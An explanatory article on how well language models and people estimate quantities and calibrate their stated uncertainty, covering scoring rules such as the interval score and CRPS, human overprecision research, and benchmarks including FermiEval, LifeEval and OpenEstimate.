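# How well language models estimate quantities and state their uncertainty

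## Quantitative estimates and how their uncertainty is scored

Many people now ask language models for numbers, such as the size of a market, the length of a building project, the death toll of an ongoing war, or next year's price of copper. Sometimes the model has learned a published figure from its training text. Otherwise, its answer is an estimate. A user who wants to rely on it needs to know how far off such estimates usually are, and whether the true value falls inside the model's stated range as often as the model claims.

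### A worked estimate

A Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is a rough figure for an unknown quantity, made by breaking the quantity into parts one can guess and combining the guesses. The textbook example is the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The city has about 2.7 million people, or 1.08 million households at 2.5 people each. If one household in twenty owns a piano, there are 54,000 pianos. If each piano needs tuning once a year, and a tuner services four a day on 250 days a year, each tuner handles 1,000 pianos a year and the city has work for about 54 tuners.

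Anyone can look up the population and the household size. The other three inputs are guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two. These errors multiply when the inputs are combined. If one household in ten owns a piano, pianos need tuning twice a year and a tuner does only 500 tunings a year, the answer rises eightfold, to 432. Errors of the same size in the other direction lower it to about 7.

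Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. A factor of two is 0.30 on a base-ten log scale, and three such errors in the same direction add up to 0.90, which is the factor of eight. Usually some errors are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. If the three errors are independent and each has a typical size of 0.30, their sum has a typical size of √3 × 0.30 = 0.52, or a factor of 3.3. The method depends on this partial cancellation, so it fails when a guesser tends to overestimate every input.

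Measuring error in logs also treats overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. If Chicago has 50 piano tuners, guesses of 5 and 500 are both wrong by a factor of ten, but their absolute errors are 45 and 450. Absolute errors grow with the size of the quantity, so an average over many questions mostly reflects the few with enormous answers.

Some tests ask for answers as powers of ten. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, whose answer keys give only the exponent. The answer is 3 for the force in newtons on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour, and 11 for the weight in pounds of all the ants on Earth. The keys themselves are rough. For the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania, the key gives 13, but dividing the state's 119,000 square kilometers by the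 square that a 19-millimeter coin takes up gives more than 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that correctly answered "between 14 and 15" would be marked wrong.

### How a model comes to give a number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one and appends it. The "54" in an answer was drawn this way, and a second run on the same question may produce 70. Many current models first write out some reasoning, often a decomposition like the one above, and the final figure then depends on the inputs used in that reasoning. The two ends of a range are also generated as tokens, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they match the spread of answers the model would give over a hundred runs.

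The elicitation format, or how the estimate is requested, can matter a good deal. The simplest request is for a single number. One can also ask for an interval, which is a range with the model's stated probability that it contains the true value. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *QuantSightBench* that models like GPT-5.1 give ranges unprompted when asked, for instance, for the population of Montreal in 2027. One can instead request quantiles, such as the values the quantity has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of falling below, or a full probability distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas had models choose a type of distribution and supply its parameters. The models chose normal, beta and log-normal distributions. Beta distributions suit proportions such as disease rates, and log-normal distributions suit quantities with a long upper tail, such as startup valuations.

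Two more formats measure uncertainty without asking the model to state it. One is to ask the same question many times and measure the spread of the guesses. In the other, Epstein and colleagues restricted the answer to a single whole number, the exponent, and read the probabilities that the network computed for the first token. This requires access to those probabilities, which not every company provides.

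### Inaccuracy, directional bias and miscalibration

An estimate can be wrong in several ways, and one can occur without the others. For example, three hypothetical models might estimate the values of four markets, each actually worth $100 million.

Suppose four quantities are each 100 million, and model A estimates them at 20, 25, 400 and 500 million. Each estimate is off by a factor of four or five, but the errors cancel on a log scale, since the geometric mean of the estimates is exactly 100 million. If the model's 90% intervals run from 10 million to 1 billion, they contain the true value, so a user would learn little from them but would not be misled.

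Model B's estimates are 125, 130, 130 and 135. They are closer than Model A's on every market but always too high, which is directional bias. Averaging over a hundred more markets would not remove this bias, but dividing every estimate by 1.3 would. An irrelevant number in the question can also cause directional bias, because people's estimates drift toward a number they have just seen. Psychologists call this anchoring.

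Model C gives the best estimates, 95, 98, 103 and 105 million, each with a 90% interval of plus or minus 1 million. None of the four intervals contains the true value. The model is overconfident, a form of miscalibration in which intervals are too narrow for the probability claimed. Renda and colleagues chose distributions rather than point estimates because a point estimate doesn't show whether the model's uncertainty is appropriate.

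### Coverage and sharpness

The simplest test of stated intervals is to count. Coverage is the share of questions on which the truth fell inside:

coverage = (number of questions with L ≤ y ≤ U) / (number of questions),

where L and U are the ends of the interval and y is the true value. The nominal level is the probability the model claimed, and intervals are calibrated when coverage equals it. The count is subject to chance. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 90% intervals on 100 questions will have a coverage with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A result of 85% on such a test is weak evidence of overconfidence. A result of 65% leaves no doubt.

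Coverage is also easy to get right for bad reasons. A model that always answered "between minus infinity and infinity" would have 100% coverage. A model asked for 90% intervals could be perfectly calibrated, yet useless, if it gave absurdly wide intervals on nine questions out of ten and absurdly narrow ones on the tenth. Such intervals lack sharpness, which is how narrow they are. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard reference on this subject, say a forecaster should aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. They mention forecasts of the maximum temperature in Seattle on July 4 drawn from the historical record for that date. These are calibrated by construction, but they often lack sharpness because they ignore everything particular to this year.

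### The interval score

One number that takes account of both is the interval score, which goes back to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). For an interval with nominal level 1 − α it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth misses the interval,

and lower is better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so every unit of miss costs 20. Say the answer is in powers of ten and the truth is 8. The interval [5, 7] has width 2 and misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 = 22. The interval [4, 9] contains the truth and scores its width, 5. Had the truth been 6, the narrow interval would have won, by 2 to 5. At a nominal level of 99% the multiplier is 200 and the same miss would bring [5, 7] to 202, so one cannot compare scores across nominal levels.

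The factor 2/α makes the score proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. If a forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% interval by a small amount d, the extra width adds d to the score, where lower is better. If the truth lies above the interval, the miss also shrinks by d, which takes 20d off the score. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster believes the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above it. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 5% of the forecaster's probability on each side and holds the requested 90%.

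A language model gets no reward for its score during a test, so whether the score is proper matters there mainly for ranking. Under an improper score, a model that misstates its uncertainty can beat one that states it correctly. Gneiting and Raftery showed how large the effect can be with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made of five runs of a weather model. The real errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs implied. The multiple of that spread that earned the best average score was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores. It was 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper scores, which reward a forecast for the probability it placed at or near the true value. A forecaster optimizing for either improper score would have claimed near certainty, even though the original forecasts were already too confident.

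A simulation in the same paper shows why coverage and average width are not enough to evaluate intervals, even when reported together. Gneiting and Raftery generated a random series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current value, and compared three ways to construct a 95% interval over 100,000 steps. The scores below have their signs flipped, so lower is better.

| Recipe for the 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
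|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution of the next value, given the current one | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Long-run distribution, ignoring the current value | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width that still gives 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last recipe is the best by coverage and width, but it achieves this by shrinking its interval to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict. The penalties for its misses then outweigh the benefit of the narrower intervals.

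Scale is again a problem when quantities differ greatly in size. On the raw scale, an interval from 10⁵ to 10⁷ scores about 1.8 billion if the true value is 10⁸, so results on questions about hundreds of people or dollars would barely affect the average. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take the logarithm of the true value and both ends of the interval before applying the formula. The score stays proper because the logarithm preserves order. This method works only for positive quantities, so it cannot handle a company's profit or a change in temperature, which can be negative.

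### Scoring a whole distribution

When a model gives a full distribution, an interval score would use only two points of it. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(x) for the stated probability that the quantity is at most x. As x goes up, F climbs from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knew the true value y would give a curve that stays at 0 up to y and jumps to 1 there. The CRPS takes the gap between the two curves at every x, squares it and adds up the squares:

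CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score is proper.

Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand. It is the average distance between the truth and a random draw from the distribution, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Suppose again that the truth is 8. A forecaster who answers only "6" has a CRPS of 2, because the score for a single number is its absolute error. Another forecaster says that 5 and 7 are equally likely. The average distance to the truth is again 2, but two random draws are 1 apart on average, so the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the truth were 6, the first forecast would score 0 and the second 0.5. The same calculation works for repeated guesses from a model, without fitting a curve to them.

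The example also shows that the CRPS measures more than calibration. A model that knows the subject very well but states its uncertainty somewhat wrongly can score better than a calibrated model that knows little. Renda and colleagues report the CRPS under calibration, next to a separate measure of accuracy, but it reflects the quality of the whole forecast.

### How well people do

Psychologists measured this in people decades before language models existed. Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a 1969 manuscript that circulated for years as an unpublished draft, describes the widely cited experiments. The subjects were mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each uncertain quantity, they gave five values: a median, two quartiles enclosing the middle 50%, and two extremes. One group chose extremes with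 a 1% chance of the truth lying beyond each, which makes a 98% interval. Of 880 such intervals, 54% contained the true value.

Giving other groups different wording for the extremes hardly helped. Intervals that should have contained the true value 99.8% of the time contained it 60% of the time. Intervals from "minimum possible" to "maximum possible" values contained it 53% of the time, and those from "astonishingly low" to "astonishingly high" values contained it 62% of the time. The middle ranges were also too narrow. According to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Alpert and Raiffa found twice as many true values outside the 50% ranges as inside.

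Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. Further groups answered ten questions, received a long report on their results urging them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and answered ten more. In two of the groups combined, coverage of the 98% intervals rose from 61% to 77%. A group drawn partly from other departments improved from 79% to 91%. Even after training, the true values fell outside the intervals several times as often as the 2% the students had allowed for. The psychologist Jon Baron, whom the Columbia post quotes, takes the research since then to show that the problem is psychological and that "No mathematical method of fixing it will work consistently".

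Later work has mostly used 90% intervals and calls the effect overprecision. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish it from two other things called overconfidence. They describe the usual design, in which people answer a question such as "How long is the Nile River?" with a 90% interval. The intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Mannes and Moore, in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, found overprecision without using intervals. They inferred people's certainty from how far people shifted a single guess when errors were penalized.

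Overconfidence depends partly on how the question is asked. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found much less of it when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave a range. Some of the misses occurred because the widths of the ranges varied at random. Even if the widths are right on average, this variation makes the narrow ranges miss more correct answers than the wide ones add. The larger cause was that the ranges were too narrow overall, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been given how much people knew.

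Dorst and Mandelkern, in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, doubt that people are irrational to give intervals that are too narrow. They cite a result in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave one range, and 57% when they gave the lower and upper bounds as separate answers. They also argue that people rightly trade accuracy for information in ordinary conversation; for example, a dinner guest who says "5:30ish" is more helpful than one who allows for any time up to eight. One reader commented under the essay that people are only being asked to widen their ranges when a researcher explicitly requests 90% intervals, not when they talk over dinner. This seems right for anyone who has to act on such an interval. The format of the question still matters, however. In a study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, experts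 first gave a realistic range with no set probability and then rated their confidence in it, and 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time.

Expertise does not eliminate overprecision. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices missed about equally often. Having the data at hand does not help much either. In an experiment Brown reported in 1973, 31 people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index with years of past values in front of them, and 42% of the outcomes fell outside their 98% intervals.

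Weather forecasters are the exception. When Murphy and Winkler asked some of them for 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, the intervals contained the actual temperature 73% of the time in one experiment and 79% in another. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the outcome a day later. This feedback probably doesn't fully explain their calibration, because a movie expert who forecast attendance at two local theaters for over a year, and learned each result, improved only in the first few days.

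*Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (Moore, 2022) attributes overprecision to people's failure to consider all the ways they could be wrong. *Wide of the Mark* reports that, for chance events with known probabilities, people gave distributions that were too wide. This seems to contradict the rest of the literature, but it fits Moore's account, because people can easily see every way of being wrong about dice or coins. Someone estimating the length of the Nile may have confused miles with kilometers or be thinking of another river, and an interval drawn around the remembered figure doesn't allow for such mistakes.

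## Interval tests on Fermi questions

Researchers can test a language model the way Alpert and Raiffa tested students, by asking for intervals on questions with known answers and counting how many intervals miss the answer. The first large collection of Fermi questions for AI systems instead tested whether a model could break a problem into sensible parts. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) presented it in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, with 928 questions from web pages, quizzes and olympiads, such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket. The model answered with a single number, or with a short program that calculated one from listed facts, and did not have to state how sure it was.

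An exact answer scored 1 point, and the score fell by a third of a point for each power of ten of error, to a minimum of zero. T5, a Google language model, scored 0.21 after further training on Fermi questions. Answering 1,000 to every question would have scored 0.22. Models have improved since then, so these scores may not reflect how well current models do.

One of T5's few good answers came from a meaningless calculation. Asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, T5 multiplied 10,000 airborne people by 10 "stations in Europe" and got 100,000. The reference answer was 85,090, so the estimate earned 0.98 points. A user can't spot this kind of luck from a single number, but a very wide range next to it would have been a warning.

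### Coverage in FermiEval

In their FermiEval benchmark, published in October 2025, Epstein and colleagues asked models for ranges. They used 500 of their 1,000 Science Olympiad questions to fit corrections and the other 500 for testing. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI, named Grok-3-mini in the paper's text and Grok-4-fast in its results table.

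Epstein and colleagues asked the models for two whole numbers, L and U, such that the answer lay between 10 to the power L and 10 to the power U with a stated probability. They repeated this for probabilities of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%. The models could reason briefly before answering, but the whole reply had to stay under 256 tokens.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time. Three open-weight models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-32B, were also overconfident. The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's coverage at three confidence levels. The last column below is a calculation for comparison.

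| Nominal level | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | Coverage if every interval were too narrow by the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% |

If errors, measured in powers of ten, follow a bell curve, then 63% coverage at the 90% level means that the intervals are about 55% as wide as they should be. If a model were always overconfident by this factor, its users could compensate by asking for a higher level, since asking for 99% intervals would give them 84% coverage.

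GPT-4o-mini's users had no such remedy, because asking for 99% instead of 90% raised coverage by only one percentage point, less than the standard error of about two points on 500 questions. The dip at 95% could also be chance. The model apparently gave much the same range whichever probability the prompt named, so the percentage carried almost no information. This is a worse fault than the shortfall, because users can correct for a steady shortfall if they know its size. The coverage of Alpert and Raiffa's students also barely depended on the level requested.

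Judging by their interval scores, the other two models seem to have behaved in the same way. Between the 90% and 99% levels, the penalty for each unit by which an interval misses the true value rises tenfold. A calibrated forecaster whose errors follow a bell curve would widen its intervals enough that its average score rose by only 40%. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 27.9 to 237.6, Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 31.0 to 321.9 and the Grok model's from 28.9 to 318.6. These increases are close to the tenfold rise in the penalty, so the misses hardly shrank. This evidence is weaker than the coverage figures because a few misses too large for any sensible widening to cover could account for much of the rise. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model draws on only part of its own distribution each time it answers, which would limit coverage in this way.

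### Answer keys, whole numbers and newer models

Some misses may come from wrong answer keys, like the one for the Pennsylvania pennies, though nobody knows how many keys are wrong. Wrong keys would lower coverage at every confidence level. They would also make coverage rise less from one level to the next, because a slightly wider interval around the right answer would still miss a badly wrong key. But when Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities GPT-4o-mini computed for its first token, the 99% intervals contained 90% of the same keys. Wrong keys therefore probably don't explain most of the gap between 64% and 99%, although a wide enough interval will also contain some wrong keys.

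The restriction to whole powers of ten is a less serious problem. A model cannot widen a range by half a power, so its 90% and 95% intervals could be identical. But the prompt told the models to name a single power of ten only if at least the requested probability lay there. A model with accurate beliefs that followed this instruction and rounded its other ranges outward would have coverage at or above the nominal level. The restriction therefore can't explain why an interval given for both levels misses a third of the answers.

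The choice of models is a bigger limitation. All three were small, inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and the 256-token limit left little room for reasoning. Current flagship models are much more capable and often reason at length before they answer, so the 65% figure is weak evidence of how often their intervals would contain the truth.

The 2026 tests closest to FermiEval require a different kind of answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses Fermi questions, but asks for one number and a confidence from 0 to 100. In one version, the prompt instructs the model to find a lower bound, tighten its bounds and report their geometric mean. The model must write its estimate and confidence before the bounds, so the written bounds can't have shaped the estimate unless the model worked them out beforehand. The study's main finding, that models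 err on the same questions and that this limits the gain from combining their answers, concerns accuracy rather than coverage.

*CausalDS* (2026) tests intervals on a different task, in which twelve models analyzed data sets and estimated the size of causal effects with 95% intervals. In 72.5% of the intervals that missed the true value, the estimate and the middle of the interval were both within 25% of it. These intervals were in roughly the right place but would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. Narrow intervals persisted even though a model can calculate a margin of error from the data, which it can't do for the weight of the world's ants.

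Models adjust their ranges to the question to some extent. In Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting tests, every model gave wider intervals, relative to the true value, on questions where its midpoint was further off. Some models matched width to error much more closely than others.

### LifeEval: the width is fixed and the model supplies the probability

FermiEval sets the probability and lets the model choose the width of the range. LifeEval, a test from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), instead sets the width and asks for the probability. A typical question asks how old an American man who has lived at least 25 years will be when he dies. The model gives an age and the probability that it is within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the age already reached and the permitted error, or radius, which is 1, 5, 10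 or 20 years.

The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess k and a radius r it is

P(k, r) = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the probability that someone of that sex and current age reaches age i, and qᵢ is the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. The score doesn't depend on when any one person died. A model that says "35%" when the tables give 30% is overconfident by 5 points on that question, with no element of luck.

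The tables also give an objective measure of difficulty. Every question has a best possible guess, and the probability that it falls within the radius is the highest any model can achieve. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus this maximum. Guessing within 20 years for a man who has reached 80 is easy, while guessing within one year for a man of 25 is very hard. The maximum averages 56.8% across the whole test.

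They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, five of which their makers marketed as reasoning models. Ten of the eleven guessed ages almost equally well, with an average probability of success between 53.0% and 54.5%, but they differed in how well their confidence matched their chance of success. The slope in the table is how many points overconfidence rises for each extra point of difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The last column is the share of responses that appeared to use specific figures from the life tables.

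| Model | Actual probability of success | Stated confidence | Slope | Strong signs of table use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 | 71.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 | 50.1% |
| *Chat models* | | | | |
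| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 | 9.9% |

Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident of guessing within one year as within twenty. This is the same problem as the flat coverage in FermiEval, where GPT-4o-mini barely changed its range when the probability changed. Neither model connected the width of a range with the chance that it contains the true value.

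The reasoning models' stated confidence tracked the actual probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Some of them may have recalled the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every written explanation for signs of this, then repeated the analysis on the responses without any. The pattern held, but only 35 to 45 responses each remained for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the best evidence that a model can do well without recalling the tables, with 692 responses remaining and a slope of 0.18.

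### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Averaged over all eleven models, stated confidence at the one-year radius was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At the twenty-year radius, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary multiple-choice tests. GPT-4o correctly answered 36% of logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an average confidence of 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, it answered 93% correctly with 79% confidence. The pattern depends on how hard the questions are for the model being tested. o3 answered 97% of the same logic questions correctly and was underconfident, at 82%.

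Random error in stated confidence can produce some of this. If the true chance of success is 9.6%, a stated confidence can be at most 9.6 points too low but as much as 90 points too high, so the errors tend to be upward. At a true chance of 92%, they tend to be downward. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect is a noisy link between confidence and accuracy. A model could therefore be overconfident on hard questions without any general tendency to state high confidence. But noise alone doesn't explain the results for a model like Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence didn't fall at all as the questions got harder.

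### Comparisons with people

People adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder, and some models adjust it even less. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found this for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on question sets of varying difficulty.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people and chatbots did the same tasks, including football predictions and guessing what a sketch depicted. The fourth study, from early 2025, is the closest to a Fermi quiz because all its questions had numeric answers that are hard to look up. In one question, participants read that 522 Major League Baseball players hit at least one home run in 2024, and had to say whether more or fewer than 75 of them hit exactly one. The true number was 69.

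The 110 human participants answered 22 such questions once, and each of four chatbots answered them 100 times. After a practice round, the participants and chatbots predicted how many questions they would answer correctly, and at the end they estimated how many they had. Guessing at random would give 11 correct answers on average.

| | Correct answers | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
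| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

The people did no better than chance, and on average they predicted that result. Gemini did worse than chance but predicted that it would do well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most correct answers and was the only chatbot to predict a lower score than it got.

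Cash and colleagues mainly compare the average distance between each participant's prediction and actual score. Before the test, this distance was about the same for ChatGPT-4o and the people, at 3.4 and 3.5 questions. Some people predicted far too many correct answers and others far too few, so their errors nearly canceled out when averaged. ChatGPT-4o's predictions varied little from run to run and were on average 3.3 too high. A hundred runs of one model vary much less than a hundred people do, and averaging the runs doesn't remove an error they share.

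The format may also have helped the human participants, who chose between "more" and "fewer". Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave ranges. The participants asked about home run hitters might not have given well-calibrated intervals for the number.

The evidence is mixed on whether models learn from taking a test. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterward. This fits the sketching game, where Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted it would recognize 10 of 20 drawings, recognized 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had recognized 14.4. On the numeric questions, however, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores after the test, while the average human estimate moved further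 away.

Across all five studies, Cash and colleagues compared a chatbot's calibration with people's 24 times. The chatbot was better in 13 comparisons, equal in 4 and worse in 7. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, reach a conclusion less favorable to the models, based on reasoning problems. The tasks and models differ too much for either result to show whether people or models are generally more overconfident.

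Don Moore, a co-author of the LifeEval study, has designed two more direct comparisons. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes the first, which is to ask for a whole distribution and compare its spread with that of the true one. This measures overprecision separately from the accuracy of a best guess. In the second, people and models guess how others answered a survey, as on the game show Family Feud, and then estimate their own performance and that of others. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* invited forecasts of the outcome until November 30, 2026, before the release of any results.

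### Difficulty, memory and search

How overconfident a model looks in a quiz depends heavily on the choice of questions. If LifeEval had used only the one-year radius, the eleven models would have appeared overconfident by 25 points on average. With only the twenty-year radius, they would have appeared underconfident by 11 or 12 points. The 65% coverage in FermiEval was likewise measured on a particular set of competition questions. A stronger model might do better on them because they are easier for it, and still give intervals that are far too narrow on questions that are hard for it.

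Comparisons within a quiz are more reliable. GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions at 90% and 99% confidence, so their difficulty can't explain why its coverage stayed the same. A quiz can likewise show that one model's intervals are better than another's on those questions, even if neither model would have the same coverage when estimating market sizes or construction times.

Memorization is harder to rule out, because Epstein and colleagues took their questions and answer keys from a public online repository. A model whose training data included it may have learned some of the answers. This would tend to raise coverage, so the same models might do even worse on quantities they have never seen. Web search creates a similar problem for tests of chatbots. Oppenheimer told Bittel that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and given "a perfect answer and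 given a perfect confidence calibration". Such a result would not show how well the chatbot estimates numbers that no website contains.

The fifth study by Cash and colleagues avoided both problems by using unpublished data from an unnamed university. Participants answered 30 questions, such as whether the most expensive jacket in the university's bookstore cost more or less than $125. People predicted 18.0 correct answers and got 15.5. ChatGPT-4o predicted 22.7 and got 16.3, barely better than chance, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted 18.9 and got 19.3.

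## Estimates of statistics that were never published

A quiz with published answers may test a model's recall rather than its ability to estimate. Models can even recognize some data sets from a single row. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, showed models one row from each of 11 data sets, without column names, and asked which data set it came from. GPT-3.5 identified six, Gemini 1.5 Pro five and Llama 2 70B two. Unpublished data, like those Cash and colleagues used, avoid this problem but are slow and expensive to collect.

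For OpenEstimate, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Renda and colleagues used existing data sets to calculate figures that probably nobody had published. For example, the average weight of American adults is easy to look up, but probably no publication gives the average for those over 40 who have diabetes and elevated cholesterol and take medication for depression. A model has to infer it from related facts, such as how weight differs between people with and without diabetes.

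### Drawing the questions

Of the 178 statistics, 74 come from NHANES (a US government health survey), 61 from PitchBook (a database of company funding), and 43 from salaries in Glassdoor job listings. A program randomly selects up to three attributes, keeps the rows that match, and averages a quantity across them. It discards a group if too few rows remain, or if the group's average is within 5% or one standard error of the average for the whole data set.

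These rules stop a model from getting every answer right by repeating the overall average, but that average could still be a decent guess for many groups. Nineteen of the statistics have no conditions, and some figures of this kind, such as the share of Americans with diabetes, are well known.

The "true" values also contain sampling error, because each is an average over a limited number of rows. The selection rule makes this worse, since a group whose average is far off by chance is more likely to pass. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), which tests models on unpublished breakdowns of a 2024 US survey, notes the same "winner's curse" in one of its figures.

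### Measuring a guess in observations

The OpenEstimate prompt describes the quantity and its units, then asks for some reasoning, a type of distribution (normal, lognormal or beta) and its parameters. It specifies that the distribution should express uncertainty about the group's average, not the differences between individuals. For example, people's weights commonly differ by 20 kilograms or more, but a well-informed guesser could know a group's average to within a few kilograms.

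Suppose that a model answers the question about adults with diabetes with a normal distribution that has a mean of 90 kg and a standard deviation of 4 kg, and that the survey file gives 94 kg. (The question is one of the paper's examples, but these numbers are invented.) The guess is off by 4 kg. To judge whether that is good, Renda and colleagues compare it with what a user could learn from a small sample. They draw five people at random from the group, estimate the average from those five, and repeat this to find the typical error. For n observations it is roughly

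typical error = 0.8 × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of individual values. If σ is 22 kg, five people give a typical error of 7.9 kg, so the model's guess is better. A sample would need (0.8 × 22 / 4)² people, or about 19, to do as well as the guess.

Over all the questions in a domain, most models had an average error no smaller than that of an estimate from five observations, and some did significantly worse. Renda and colleagues summarize this by saying the models' estimates are worth about five samples. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B, all from 2024 and 2025. They left Llama 3.1 8B out of most results because it misread the units and its errors were orders of magnitude larger.

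The results behind the average differ greatly between domains. The table gives the share of questions on which o4-mini's guess was closer to the truth than a sample of each size, and the share on which combining the guess with the sample was better than using the sample alone.

| Domain | Estimate | 5 observations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Guess alone | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
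| | Guess and sample | 70.4% | 65.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Funding | Guess alone | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| | Guess and sample | 69.6% | 76.5% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Salaries | Guess alone | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| | Guess and sample | 71.4% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 70.5% |

On a typical health question, the guess was about as accurate as an estimate from a sample of 10 to 20 people. On a typical salary question, it was less accurate than an estimate from five job listings. On funding questions, the guess was closer than the sample estimate about half the time, whatever the size of the sample. Since larger samples typically have smaller errors, this pattern implies that the guess was more accurate than a sample of 30 companies on about half the funding questions, and less accurate than a sample of five on nearly all the others.

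The low value for salaries doesn't necessarily mean that o4-mini knew less about them. By the formula above, a guess that is off by 10% is worth 64 observations if the standard deviation of individual values is 100% of the average, but only two or three if the standard deviation is 20%. If salaries within a group are fairly similar, the average of just five listings is already a good estimate and hard to beat.

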